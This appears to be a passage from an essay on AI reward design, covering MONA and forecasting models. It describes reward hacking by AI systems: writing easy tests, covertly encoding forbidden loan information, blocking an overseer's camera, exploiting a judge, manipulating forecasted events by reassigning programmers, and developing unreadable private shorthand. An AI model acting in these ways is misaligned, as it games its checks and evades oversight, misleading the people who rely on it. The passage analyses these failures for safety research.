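MONA was tested in three simple settings. With ordinary training, a language model that wrote both a program and its tests learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Another wrote a summary of a loan application that secretly included information it wasn't supposed to use, then relied on that information when deciding. In a grid world, an agent blocked a camera so that it could collect rewards for moving extra boxes. MONA prevented these strategies without anyone having to detect them.

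MONA lowers the measured reward. This doesn't matter if the extra reward came from cheating, but MONA also doesn't reward good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. An agent learning chess this way from a weak player would have little reason to sacrifice a piece for an advantage many moves later. MONA also still requires good judgment from the overseer, who can approve a single harmful action by mistake.

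Some forecasting systems already limit credit in a similar way. Chai and colleagues reward each segment of research for its own quality. Ye, Zhang and colleagues have one version of their model keep notes from one forecast date to the next, but they don't credit the notes for improving later forecasts. They treat this as a simplification to fix in future work. Crediting the notes might make them more useful, but it would also allow the model to learn a private shorthand that people can't read.

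### Plausibility, luck and influence

A model can exploit either kind of reward. It can win approval for its reasoning with arguments that only sound good, and it can earn outcome rewards by luck or by influencing the events it predicts.

Luck is the easiest of these to deal with because it tends to cancel out over enough independent questions. A judge's biases remain however many questions are used, and more training gives the model more opportunities to exploit them. This is the main reason to train a model on outcomes if it only forecasts.

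Such a model also has little opportunity to influence events, and none if it trains on past ones. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids leaked answers by training on live questions. It generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts and adds the rewards when the events resolve. The model could in principle influence these live events, but developers can largely prevent this by hiding the training forecasts, much as Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed, and by giving the model read-only tools.

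A model that acts has many more ways to influence its reward. Suppose an AI agent forecasts whether a software release will be late and also assigns the programmers. It can get a perfect Brier score by moving the best programmers to another project and forecasting a delay with certainty. More data would strengthen this behavior because it is reliably rewarded. Rewarding the agent for timely releases would remove this incentive but create one to declare unfinished software ready.

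A safer design uses separate models for forecasting and for managing the project. The forecaster only makes forecasts, and is trained on the outcomes of past events. The manager is trained on the approval of an overseer, who uses the forecaster to predict the likely effects of each action. The overseer's approval then depends less on how plausible a plan sounds. But training the manager to win approval also rewards it for finding plans that the forecaster wrongly predicts will succeed. The overseer would have to keep comparing the forecasts for approved plans with what actually happens, and stop the training if the plans start to do worse than predicted.
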